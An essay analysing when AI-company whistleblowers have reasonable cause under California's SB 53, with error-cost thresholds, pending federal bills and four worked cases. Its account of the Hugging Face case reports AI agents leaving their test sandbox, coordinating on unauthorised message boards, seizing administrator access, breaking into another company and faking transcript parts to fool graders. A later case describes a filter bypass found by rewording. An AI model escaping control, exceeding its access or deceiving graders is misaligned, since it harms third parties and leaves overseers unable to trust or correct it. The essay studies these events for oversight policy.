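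The rule has a problem when L is very large. If each life is worth $10 million, roughly the figure American agencies use, the deaths of all eight billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion. A $10 million precaution would then be worth taking against a one-in-eight-billion chance of extinction. Nobody can show that a new technology carries less risk than that, so the rule seems to justify any precaution against anything. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed mugger persuades Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising him an enormous reward.

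A small probability can be worth acting on if there is evidence for it. If astronomers measured an asteroid's orbit and calculated a one-in-a-million chance that it would hit Earth, it would be sensible to spend money on that risk. But giving a one-in-eight-billion chance that a chatbot update ends the world only means "I can't rule it out." It is as easy to imagine the precaution causing the disaster, perhaps by letting a more reckless developer get ahead, and no evidence shows which is more likely. Courts usually exclude such guesses before they weigh anything. EU officials, for example, can't act on a "purely hypothetical" risk, however terrible the outcome would be.

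This solves the problem for invented dangers, but not for enormous dangers supported by real evidence. If good tests supported a 0.1% chance of extinction, the formula would still justify almost any precaution with a finite downside. The main reason to hesitate would be that the precaution might also do enormous harm.

People who discuss a pause disagree about how much harm it could do and whether it could be reversed. Katja Grace, who co-founded AI Impacts, considers the stakes of regulating AI too much "minuscule" next to those of regulating it too little. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, also expects that a society that stopped developing AI would probably start again fairly soon. The pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential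 risk, and that a pause could prevent it from ever being built because investment in AI depends on momentum that would be hard to recover.

C therefore depends heavily on whether a pause is reversible. If it is, C is what people lose by getting AI's benefits some years later. If it isn't, C includes all the benefits that people never receive, and the formula isn't useful until somebody estimates them. This doesn't apply to a confidential letter, because a letter can't end AI development.

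### From a letter to a ban

The formula so far assumes that acting always prevents the loss, which is plainly untrue of a letter. If a step would avert the disaster only with probability r, its benefit falls from L to rL, and the line becomes

p > C ÷ (C + rL)

Here are some invented figures for the researcher's model, assuming that an attack would do $10 billion of harm:

| Decision | Cost of a false alarm (C) | Chance of averting the disaster (r) | Probability needed |
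|---|---|---|---|
| Protect a confidential report | $100,000 | 2% | 0.05% |
| Open an inquiry | $500,000 | 5% | 0.1% |
| Make the company tell a regulator | $2 million | 10% | 0.2% |
| Delay the release by a month | $100 million | 50% | 2% |
| Ban the model | $5 billion | 90% | 36% |

The danger is the same in every row, but a ban requires about 700 times the probability that protecting a report does. The researcher's 1.2% probability is enough for the first three decisions but not for a month's delay.

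If the researcher's errors are unrelated, the plausible range is roughly 0.15% to 4%. Any probability in that range is high enough to protect the report and open an inquiry but far too low for a ban, so a better test is unlikely to change those decisions. It could easily change the decision about a month's delay, because confirming the model's ability would raise the estimate to 2%, the threshold for that delay. A week's delay to run the test might be the best choice. If that week's delay cost $25 million and had a 40% chance of averting the disaster, it would be worthwhile at any probability above 0.6%.

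Different guesses would change all of these thresholds, and reports can do harm beyond taking up staff time. Officials who receive too many weak reports may overlook a good one, as the FDA found with drug trials. A report can also reveal trade secrets or dangerous information. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, written before SB 53 passed, warns that if a law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could get a competitor's model weights by hiring one of the competitor's employees. Such a law could also protect someone who published details that helped others reproduce a dangerous capability. For example, the researcher's files might contain the instructions that got the volunteers most of the way to growing a virus.

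The harm a report can do depends on who reads it. In a letter to the Attorney General, the researcher can give the scores, explain how staff marked the test and leave out the laboratory steps. An official who needs the steps can ask for them through a secure channel. But nobody can take back a newspaper story, so an employee should have stronger evidence before going to the press, or a good reason to think that confidential reports won't work.

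Federal trade secret law makes even a confidential report harder than it should be. Since 2016 it has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An employee who reports a danger that doesn't involve lawbreaking can't clearly rely on that immunity.

### What would let the government stop a model?

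Several proposals from 2026 would let officials make the decisions at the bottom of that table. None had become law by early December.

The strictest threshold is in a draft bill that Anthropic showed to members of Congress and that Politico obtained in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Independent evaluators would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report such a risk to the Commerce Department. Developers could pay these evaluators, as long as payment didn't depend on the results.

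The casualty and damage figures match those in SB 53, but SB 53 requires a "material" risk instead of an imminent one. Blocking a model can reasonably require more evidence than protecting a letter, but imminence is a poor way to set that higher bar because it concerns when the harm will happen, not how good the evidence is. A 90% chance of an attack in a year might fail the test, while a 5% chance of one next week might pass. The best time to stop a dangerous model is before its release, when an attack may still be months away. If the developer lets people download the model, officials can't get it back.

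Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft bill might make preventing a dangerous release legally harder than it is today. An Anthropic spokesperson defended the draft as sensible policies that the company had been advocating since June.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a broader standard six weeks after the leak, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Amodei wants the government to be able to block a company from releasing a model commercially, or from training or using it internally, if doing so presents "an unacceptable risk to the public." This standard sets no minimum number of casualties and doesn't require the harm to be imminent. Officials could weigh probability, severity and benefits, but they would also have to decide how much risk is too much. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process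 to prevent arbitrary or secretive decisions.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, doubts that any process can avoid contested judgement calls while the science of risk assessment is so immature. Lifland still supports the power because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

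Amodei's proposed waiting period requires much less evidence. A developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. Officials would only have to show that the model was significantly more capable, not that it was dangerous. Lifland estimates that, if the rule applied to every improvement from January 2027, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Lifland describes both figures as highly uncertain. Based on these estimates, the rule would probably do only modest good, but imposing it unnecessarily would also do much less harm than an unnecessary ban.

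In Congress, the SAFE AI Act would let the government stop a model in an emergency. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs describes the trigger as "a serious and immediate danger" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The word "immediate" creates much the same problem as "imminent." Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* calls the phrase a standard of judgement, not a measurement. It makes the same criticism of California's November recommendations, which would let the state order a shutdown in an emergency. The later discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Officials would then depend less on developers' summaries or on an employee's willingness to write a letter.

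Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes it as the part of their earlier Great American AI Act draft that dealt with oversight of frontier models. Policy Gradients explains that the bill includes a power to suspend a model's development or deployment. Transformer reports that Trahan's revised version sets no binding federal safety standards. Without such standards to enforce, officials who wanted to block a model would presumably need evidence of the danger itself.

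Under the June draft, an event could be a critical safety incident without causing actual harm, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bureau of AI reports that the revised bill also covers near misses. A near miss is useful evidence because it shows that several safeguards can fail together, which a capability test usually can't.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service lists as introduced on December 3, would go further by requiring approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Doubt would therefore tend to work against the developer, but the approval requirement doesn't determine how much evidence the developer needs. An agency could approve every model unless it found a specific danger, which would be close to the current position with a waiting period added. Or it could refuse every model whose developer hadn't ruled out such a danger, which could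 amount to a ban.

A less burdensome measure is to make sure that a shutdown would work. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). Legislators don't need evidence against a particular model to require this, because it is a precaution.

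### Should employees need less evidence?

SB 53 may discourage useful reports. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* calls catastrophic risk "a high and difficult-to-calculate bar", and LawAI worries that it will have a chilling effect on employees. LawAI considers "reasonable cause to believe" a whistleblower-friendly standard, but objects to how large the danger has to be and how few kinds of incident count. New York, by comparison, protects workers who report a risk of significant harm to even one person.

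The error-cost rule explains the chilling effect. The public bears most of the loss from a missed danger, but the employee bears much of the burden of reporting it. A researcher may be confident that the danger is real and still not know whether a judge will think it big enough. If there is a one-in-three chance that the judge won't, the researcher is risking a career for little personal gain. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 per violation for retaliation, which won't deter one with revenue above $500 million, although the employee can also sue for damages. The Act doesn't protect outside evaluators, even if they ran the test.

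The high threshold serves to direct the Attorney General's attention towards disasters, and employees who report violations of law don't have to meet it. But it excludes some serious dangers. In one of LawAI's examples, a model gives terrorists extremely effective help with conventional explosives. The resulting attack could kill hundreds of people, but conventional explosives aren't on SB 53's list of weapons.

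LawAI suggests protecting anyone who believes in good faith that they are reporting a substantial and specific potential danger to public health, public safety or national security. Illinois already uses a good-faith test for dangers to employees and the public. The test depends on sincerity, which employees can judge for themselves, so they wouldn't have to predict how a judge will assess their probability estimates. Adopting this test would also end the mismatch between SB 53's standards for using the anonymous internal channel and for protection from retaliation.

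A good-faith rule could protect people who are sincere but careless. It might have protected McLaughlin, the Washington police officer who believed a rumour and never checked it. Employers would also find it hard to prove that someone didn't believe what they wrote. These problems are tolerable if the report goes to one official who can discard it, but much less tolerable if it goes to the public. LawAI similarly suggests that, if companies are worried about their secrets, protection could be limited to reports made to a designated government office.

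Lawmakers could instead ask whether the employee reasonably expected the report to reduce the chance of a catastrophe. Under this standard, the researcher wouldn't have to argue that 1.2% is a "substantial" danger. They would only need to explain that officials don't know about the test result and could press for better filters if they did. The standard would also cover an employee who can't estimate the risk but knows that the company skipped an important evaluation.

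However, almost any information about a powerful model might reduce the risk very slightly, so the test would have to require a minimum reduction to avoid the same problem as Pascal's mugging. The test would also make the employee's protection depend on the government's ability to act. LawAI points out that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law, and that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make companies change their behaviour. A company could argue that the letter was never going to achieve anything and so didn't deserve protection. Lawmakers could avoid this by protecting employees who meet either this test or the current one.

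### Should developers have to prove safety?

All of these reforms rely on someone other than the developer to warn of the danger. A more ambitious reform would require developers to show that a model is safe before releasing it, as drug companies must with a new drug. Developers are best placed to produce that evidence.

One approach requires a company to make a safety case, a structured argument that its model won't cause serious harm or escape human control. If outside auditors find the argument unconvincing, the company must halt development until it addresses their concerns. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects that nobody knows how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, even in theory, so auditors would have to rely on judgements with no principled basis while under great pressure to let development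 continue. Westover expects them to approve dangerous models, which would give the companies an official endorsement of those models.

Westover also worries about favouritism between companies and about pauses so long that a rival country builds powerful AI first. A rule about deployment doesn't stop anyone from stealing a model, or the methods for making it, before its release, and it could even discourage companies from running realistic tests in which a model might misbehave. Westover isn't asking for weaker regulation, and prefers stopgaps such as a six-month wait before developers can use a new model for AI research and limits on the computing power they spend on that research.

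A drug company can meet its burden of proof because scientists broadly agree on what a good trial looks like. They have no such agreement on how to test whether a model might help one user in ten million commit mass murder, or behave differently when it recognises a test. Auditors who insisted on real proof would therefore pass no capable model, and if they accepted a plausible story instead, the burden of proof would be a formality.

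Lawmakers could still require developers to produce evidence without requiring them to prove safety. Anthropic (2026) proposed in its June framework that developers test for a defined set of catastrophic risks, show how they have mitigated them, publish their findings and answer to an agency with the power to act. Such an agency could hold back a model whose developer hadn't run the tests, much as the FDA can put a trial on hold when a company hasn't supplied enough information. For the virology model, officials could demand a trial with a control group and block the model's release until they had the results. They would need evidence that the developer hadn't run the trial, but they wouldn't need to show that an epidemic was likely.

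## How would the threshold apply to AI evidence from 2026?

Until lawmakers adopt rules like these, officials may learn about a dangerous model only if an employee thinks the evidence is strong enough to report. SB 53's definitions and the court rulings on whistleblowers suggest five steps for judging whether the employee's belief is reasonable:

1. Name the incident the employee fears and match it to one of the three kinds in SB 53: weapons help, unsupervised attacks or crimes, or a model evading control.
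2. List the facts the employee knew on the day of the report, plus any they could easily have looked up. Leave out everything that emerged later.
3. Judge how likely the harm was, how soon it could happen and how bad it could be. Explain how a single incident could reach SB 53's threshold for casualties or property damage.
4. Weigh the evidence against the belief, such as safeguards that work or an investigation that found nothing.
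5. Ask whether a disinterested observer with the same facts could reasonably reach the employee's conclusion.

These steps test only the belief. The employee must also have a job that SB 53 covers and must report the concern to a recipient the law lists.

No court has ruled on any of the four cases below, so the answers are analysis. The first two come from real events, and the last two are hypothetical.

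### An OpenAI employee before the Hugging Face attack

Between July 11 and 13, 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Nobody at OpenAI knew this at the start of July, so it can't make an earlier belief reasonable. An employee could rely only on the warning signs that staff had already seen, which OpenAI dates in its own technical report:

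| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | A team noticed an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Agents were still using message boards in June |
| June 27 | Responders to an alert found agents using an internal software service as a message board during a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
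| July 5 | Responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the service | Staff took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and added restrictions; hacking tests resumed on July 7 |

OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. It also says that the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not see the significance of the message board in early July. Different teams therefore knew different things, so a court would have to ask what the individual employee had seen or could easily have found out.

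OpenAI's report is the main source for May and June. Wijk and colleagues mostly studied the week of the attack, and the earlier incidents from training were outside their scope. Several OpenAI researchers did tell them that models had tended to build improvised message boards since at least May. But these interviews took place after the attack, so they don't show when the researchers found out. OpenAI has an interest in how people see the incident, so its admissions are more believable than its excuses.

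California sued OpenAI on November 16. The state Attorney General's Office alleges in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that, in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. If OpenAI ignored the signs, somebody there had seen them and may have had reasonable cause to report, but if OpenAI missed them, perhaps nobody had. The state also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but the opening pages of the complaint don't give the number of incidents before July.

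The caption of California's suit against OpenAI lists unfair competition and public nuisance but not SB 53, so the court may never have to decide whether the agents posed a catastrophic risk. The state wants an order against unfair practices, repayment of money people lost, and penalties of $2,500 per violation (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). A public-interest nonprofit has also sued, alleging that OpenAI knew its agents were running amok (Law360, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). Nobody has yet proved these allegations in court.

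Suppose a security engineer who worked on the July 5 incident had written to the Attorney General on July 6, warning that OpenAI was about to restart the hacking tests. The engineer would probably count as a "covered employee". LawAI points out that critical safety incidents include some thefts of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so a broad reading of the term would include anyone who works on information security. The incident the engineer feared also fits the statute, which lists both unsupervised cyberattacks and models that evade control.

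The engineer's best argument is that the danger had already begun. Agents had got past OpenAI's controls more than once, they were sharing what they learned, and the tests would resume the next day. The engineer could expect another escape without a theory about superintelligence. This resembles the body-armour designer's case, in which the designer could point to a measurable defect in something people were about to use.

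OpenAI could answer that it had dealt with the problem. Staff had closed the routes they knew about, and the agents later escaped through a flaw that nobody had known about. OpenAI describes the incident as the result of a rare and unexpected combination of events. Even one of the outside investigators was surprised, judging by Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. But the engineer only had to foresee that the agents might get out again, not how or how many would take part. A disinterested observer could reasonably have expected that on July 6. The belief would have been much harder to defend on May 26, after a few cases of forbidden internet access.

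The size of the harm is a bigger problem for the engineer. In the real attack, the agents got into parts of Hugging Face's production systems, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. *Security incident disclosure* (Hugging Face, 2026) reports that the company had to replace credentials and hire forensic specialists. No published account mentions deaths or injuries, or puts the damage anywhere near $1 billion.

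That outcome isn't decisive, because SB 53's threshold depends on the risk rather than on what happened. Still, the engineer would have to explain how an escape could plausibly cost $1 billion, when the behaviour known at the time was cheating on tests. California's complaint describes later discoveries that would have supported that explanation, including attacks on databases of code that "powers countless applications". But OpenAI and others identified those attacks only after July, so the engineer couldn't have known about them.

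The engineer would probably have had reasonable cause to believe there was a danger, but not one large enough to meet SB 53's threshold. The pending federal bill has no minimum number of casualties, and under it, restarting the tests two days after finding the compromise might count as a failure to respond appropriately.

Reporting a violation might have worked better. California alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its secure test environments and monitoring, and broke its internal policies. If the engineer had compared OpenAI's published safety framework with the responders' findings and concluded that the company had broken a commitment, SB 53 would have protected a report of that violation without any estimate of deaths or damage.

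After the attack, an employee might also have argued that OpenAI owed the state an incident report. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says OpenAI didn't, because the law covers only incidents that injure people or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the exclusion covers only evaluations designed to provoke deception, and OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking. Wijk and colleagues found that agents faked small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they studied. OpenAI says there was little evidence that agents tried to fool human reviewers, as opposed to automated graders. The employee would also have to show that the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk, which raises the problem of size again.

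The engineer's danger report could have been much stronger if the responders had found on July 5 that agents had altered a software library that thousands of companies install automatically. The engineer could then have explained how a single incident might spread to all of those companies. The fear of a loss above $1 billion would also have had a precedent, because NotPetya spread through an update to Ukrainian accounting software.

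### Jacob Coxon's public warning

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had worked for three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He gave his reasons on X, writing that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" and risking people's lives (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

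He argued that both companies' safety work is inadequate for the pressure it is done under, though he did not accuse either of faking it. In his account, researchers see the hazards but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. He also thinks private companies should not make this decision alone.

The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. He also said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, that is, for making it reliably pursue what people intend.

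Coxon's belief is easier to defend than his choice of audience. He was evidently sincere, since he gave up his job and said he was leaving the industry. He had worked for three years at the two companies he criticised. Coxon couldn't have known of Hubinger's reply when he posted, because it came a day later, but Hubinger's statement that "we really do earnestly believe" in the danger suggests that colleagues had held this view for some time. Under *Lachance*, their agreement is some evidence but can't replace facts. Given how much informed experts disagree, a disinterested observer could reasonably conclude that advanced AI might kill a great many people.

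Extinction would easily exceed 50 deaths, so the harm is severe enough. A 10% chance within ten years also isn't "improbable" in the ordinary sense. A lawyer for Coxon could add that if people wait for a more concrete sign of superintelligence, it might be too late for anyone to control it.

The best argument on the other side is that the warning isn't specific. The quoted parts of Coxon's post name no model, test or planned release, and a critic could make the same complaint about any frontier AI company. Hubinger's figure doesn't make the warning more specific, because it is a personal estimate of the danger from AI in general, not from Anthropic's activities. Coxon's post is closer to the Senate committee's 1978 example of a general complaint about environmental policy than to its example of an engineer reporting a faulty reactor.

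SB 53 wouldn't have protected the post even if it had contained a damning test result, because the public isn't on the Act's list of recipients. *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026) reports that the post had 104 million views by the following day, so any secrets in it could not have been contained. The Act also forbids contracts that stop covered employees from reporting to the listed recipients, according to the legislative digest reproduced by the law firm Sidley. SB 53 therefore doesn't stop a company from using a confidentiality agreement against someone who posts the same information online.

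On October 5 Coxon told a New York City Council hearing that companies were being "extremely reckless given the stakes" (Jamaica Observer's *‘Reckless’ AI firms can’t control models, says whistleblower* (2026)). The council isn't on SB 53's list either. California's general whistleblower statute protects statements to a public body holding a hearing, as LawAI notes, but only if they concern a violation of law. It is unclear whether that includes a council in another state.

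Coxon faces other difficulties unrelated to the quality of his evidence. He resigned, so Anthropic could not retaliate by firing him. A pretraining researcher may not be a "covered employee", since LawAI thinks a narrow reading could limit the term to the safety team. California law would also have to govern his contract. And in January 2026, LawAI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, so Coxon might have had to show that Anthropic had since trained a model above the 10^26 threshold, which it very probably had.

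If Coxon had sent the same words to the Attorney General while still employed, he would have reached the right audience, but his words would still have lacked detail. He would probably also have needed evidence about a particular model, such as an internal test showing that it evaded controls Anthropic planned to rely on.

### A biology evaluator whose employer "cannot rule out" a capability

A hypothetical evaluator has less evidence than the virology researcher. Volunteers who used a new model scored 55% on plans for acquiring a biological weapon, while volunteers with only the internet scored 25%. Nobody has tested whether the model helps beginners in a laboratory. The company writes in its draft system card that it "cannot rule out" significant help to novices, and adds the stronger filters its safety framework requires in that case. A team spends two weeks trying to get past the filters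 and fails. The evaluator writes to the Attorney General three weeks before the company is due to release the model.

The feared incident is an attack with a biological weapon. SB 53 requires "expert-level assistance", so it isn't enough for the evaluator to report that the model helps beginners. A model could double a novice's score by explaining textbook material, and the Act excludes risks from information that is already public in similar form. The evaluator should therefore explain which answers needed an expert's judgement, without repeating the dangerous details.

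The evaluator's case is stronger because the company has a positive result from a test with a control group, not just a lack of proof of safety. The company took that result seriously enough to pay for better filters, so it would have trouble arguing in court that the result was only speculation.

The company could reply that "cannot rule out" describes the limits of its tests. Good plans also don't guarantee success in the lab, where the Boston trial found no clear benefit from AI. The company's most persuasive point is that if an employee could establish a danger just by quoting this phrase, company lawyers would delete it from every system card, and readers would learn less about what the tests had left uncertain.

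The filters probably decide the case. Suppose the evaluator is 40% confident that the model gives real help in a laboratory, and uses the virology researcher's best guesses for the other steps between a test score and a mass-casualty attack. Only the chance that the safeguards fail differs here:

| Safeguards (hypothetical numbers) | Chance they fail | Chance of a mass-casualty attack within a year |
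|---|---|---|
| Strong filters | 5% | 0.08% |
| No filters | 100% | 1.6% |

With the filters in place, the evaluator has good reason to believe the capability exists but little evidence of danger to the public. A jury could still find the belief reasonable, since two weeks of failed attempts don't prove that the filters will hold for a year, and even a 0.08% chance of mass death is worrying. But the evaluator would be in a much better position with some evidence that the filters could fail than with only a general doubt about them.

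Now suppose the company had left the filters out to avoid annoying legitimate users. The estimated risk would be 20 times as high, and release would be only three weeks away. An observer could reasonably see a specific and substantial danger, even without a laboratory trial. The company would also be breaking its published framework, and the evaluator could report that violation. Reporting the violation would be safer, because a court can more easily check whether the company kept its promise than estimate the chance of an epidemic.

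### A cyber evaluator whose model defeats a hard network

The last evaluator works for a developer whose model broke into a hardened simulated company network in all 12 test runs. As in AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra, the testers had switched off the model's safeguards and nobody was defending the network. The developer is about to sell the model to the public with filters that block requests for cyberattacks.

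The evaluator finds a rewording of a forbidden request that gets past the filters in 9 of 20 attempts, and tells the head of security. The company changes the filters, and the same wording then fails in all 20 attempts. The evaluator still thinks the model is too dangerous to release and writes to the Attorney General.

A court would have to consider the two reports separately. SB 53 covers internal reports to someone with authority to correct the problem, so it could protect the first report even if the second isn't protected. When the evaluator made the first report, the model had an impressive record and the filters were failing almost half the time. By the time of the letter, the company had fixed the known weakness. Twenty failed attempts to get past the filters are still compatible with a success rate of up to about 14%, and other wordings might work. But an employee who leaves the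 repair out of the letter would look more like McLaughlin, who disregarded facts that counted against his suspicion.

Even if the evaluator mentions the repair, the company can argue that SB 53 covers only cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight. LawAI reads this as excluding any attack that a human directs, so the Act wouldn't apply if a criminal told the model to hack a hospital.

The evaluator could answer that giving an order isn't the same as supervising the work. If a criminal types one sentence, goes to bed and finds the hospital's records encrypted in the morning, the model has chosen every step itself. The simulated network is useful evidence here because the model completed the whole attack without help. The argument fits the statute's words fairly well, but a court could prefer LawAI's reading. In that case, the evaluator might ask for the leniency Contreras received when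 he misread the Equal Pay Act, since an engineer can hardly be expected to know what "meaningful" oversight means before any judge has decided.

The evaluator must also connect the test to a loss of more than $1 billion. Breaking into one research division would rarely cause a loss that large, but an attack on a whole company can. The drugmaker Merck claimed about $1.4 billion from its property insurers after NotPetya disabled its computers. The evaluator can also cite that claim if the AI company argues that disrupted computers aren't "property damage", although an insurance policy doesn't determine what SB 53 means.

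The company also argues that a real attack is less likely to succeed because firms have people who watch for intruders, and many criminals will not find a wording that gets the model to comply. With the filters repaired, these arguments probably make the letter weak. The test shows what the model can do without safeguards, but the evaluator has no current evidence that the public version would do the same.

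Suppose instead that the head of security never answered the first report and the company kept the release date. The evaluator could then tell the Attorney General that a specific wording defeats the filters in 9 attempts out of 20, that the company has known this for weeks, and that customers will have the model on Monday. A disinterested observer could reasonably conclude that someone is likely to misuse the model soon. The company has neither disputed the evaluator's result nor fixed the weakness, though its silence doesn't prove that the model is dangerous.

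The dispute would then mostly be about whether SB 53 covers this kind of attack and whether the damage could exceed $1 billion. Neither question would arise under S. 1792, and the ignored report would be direct evidence that the company failed to respond appropriately to the danger.
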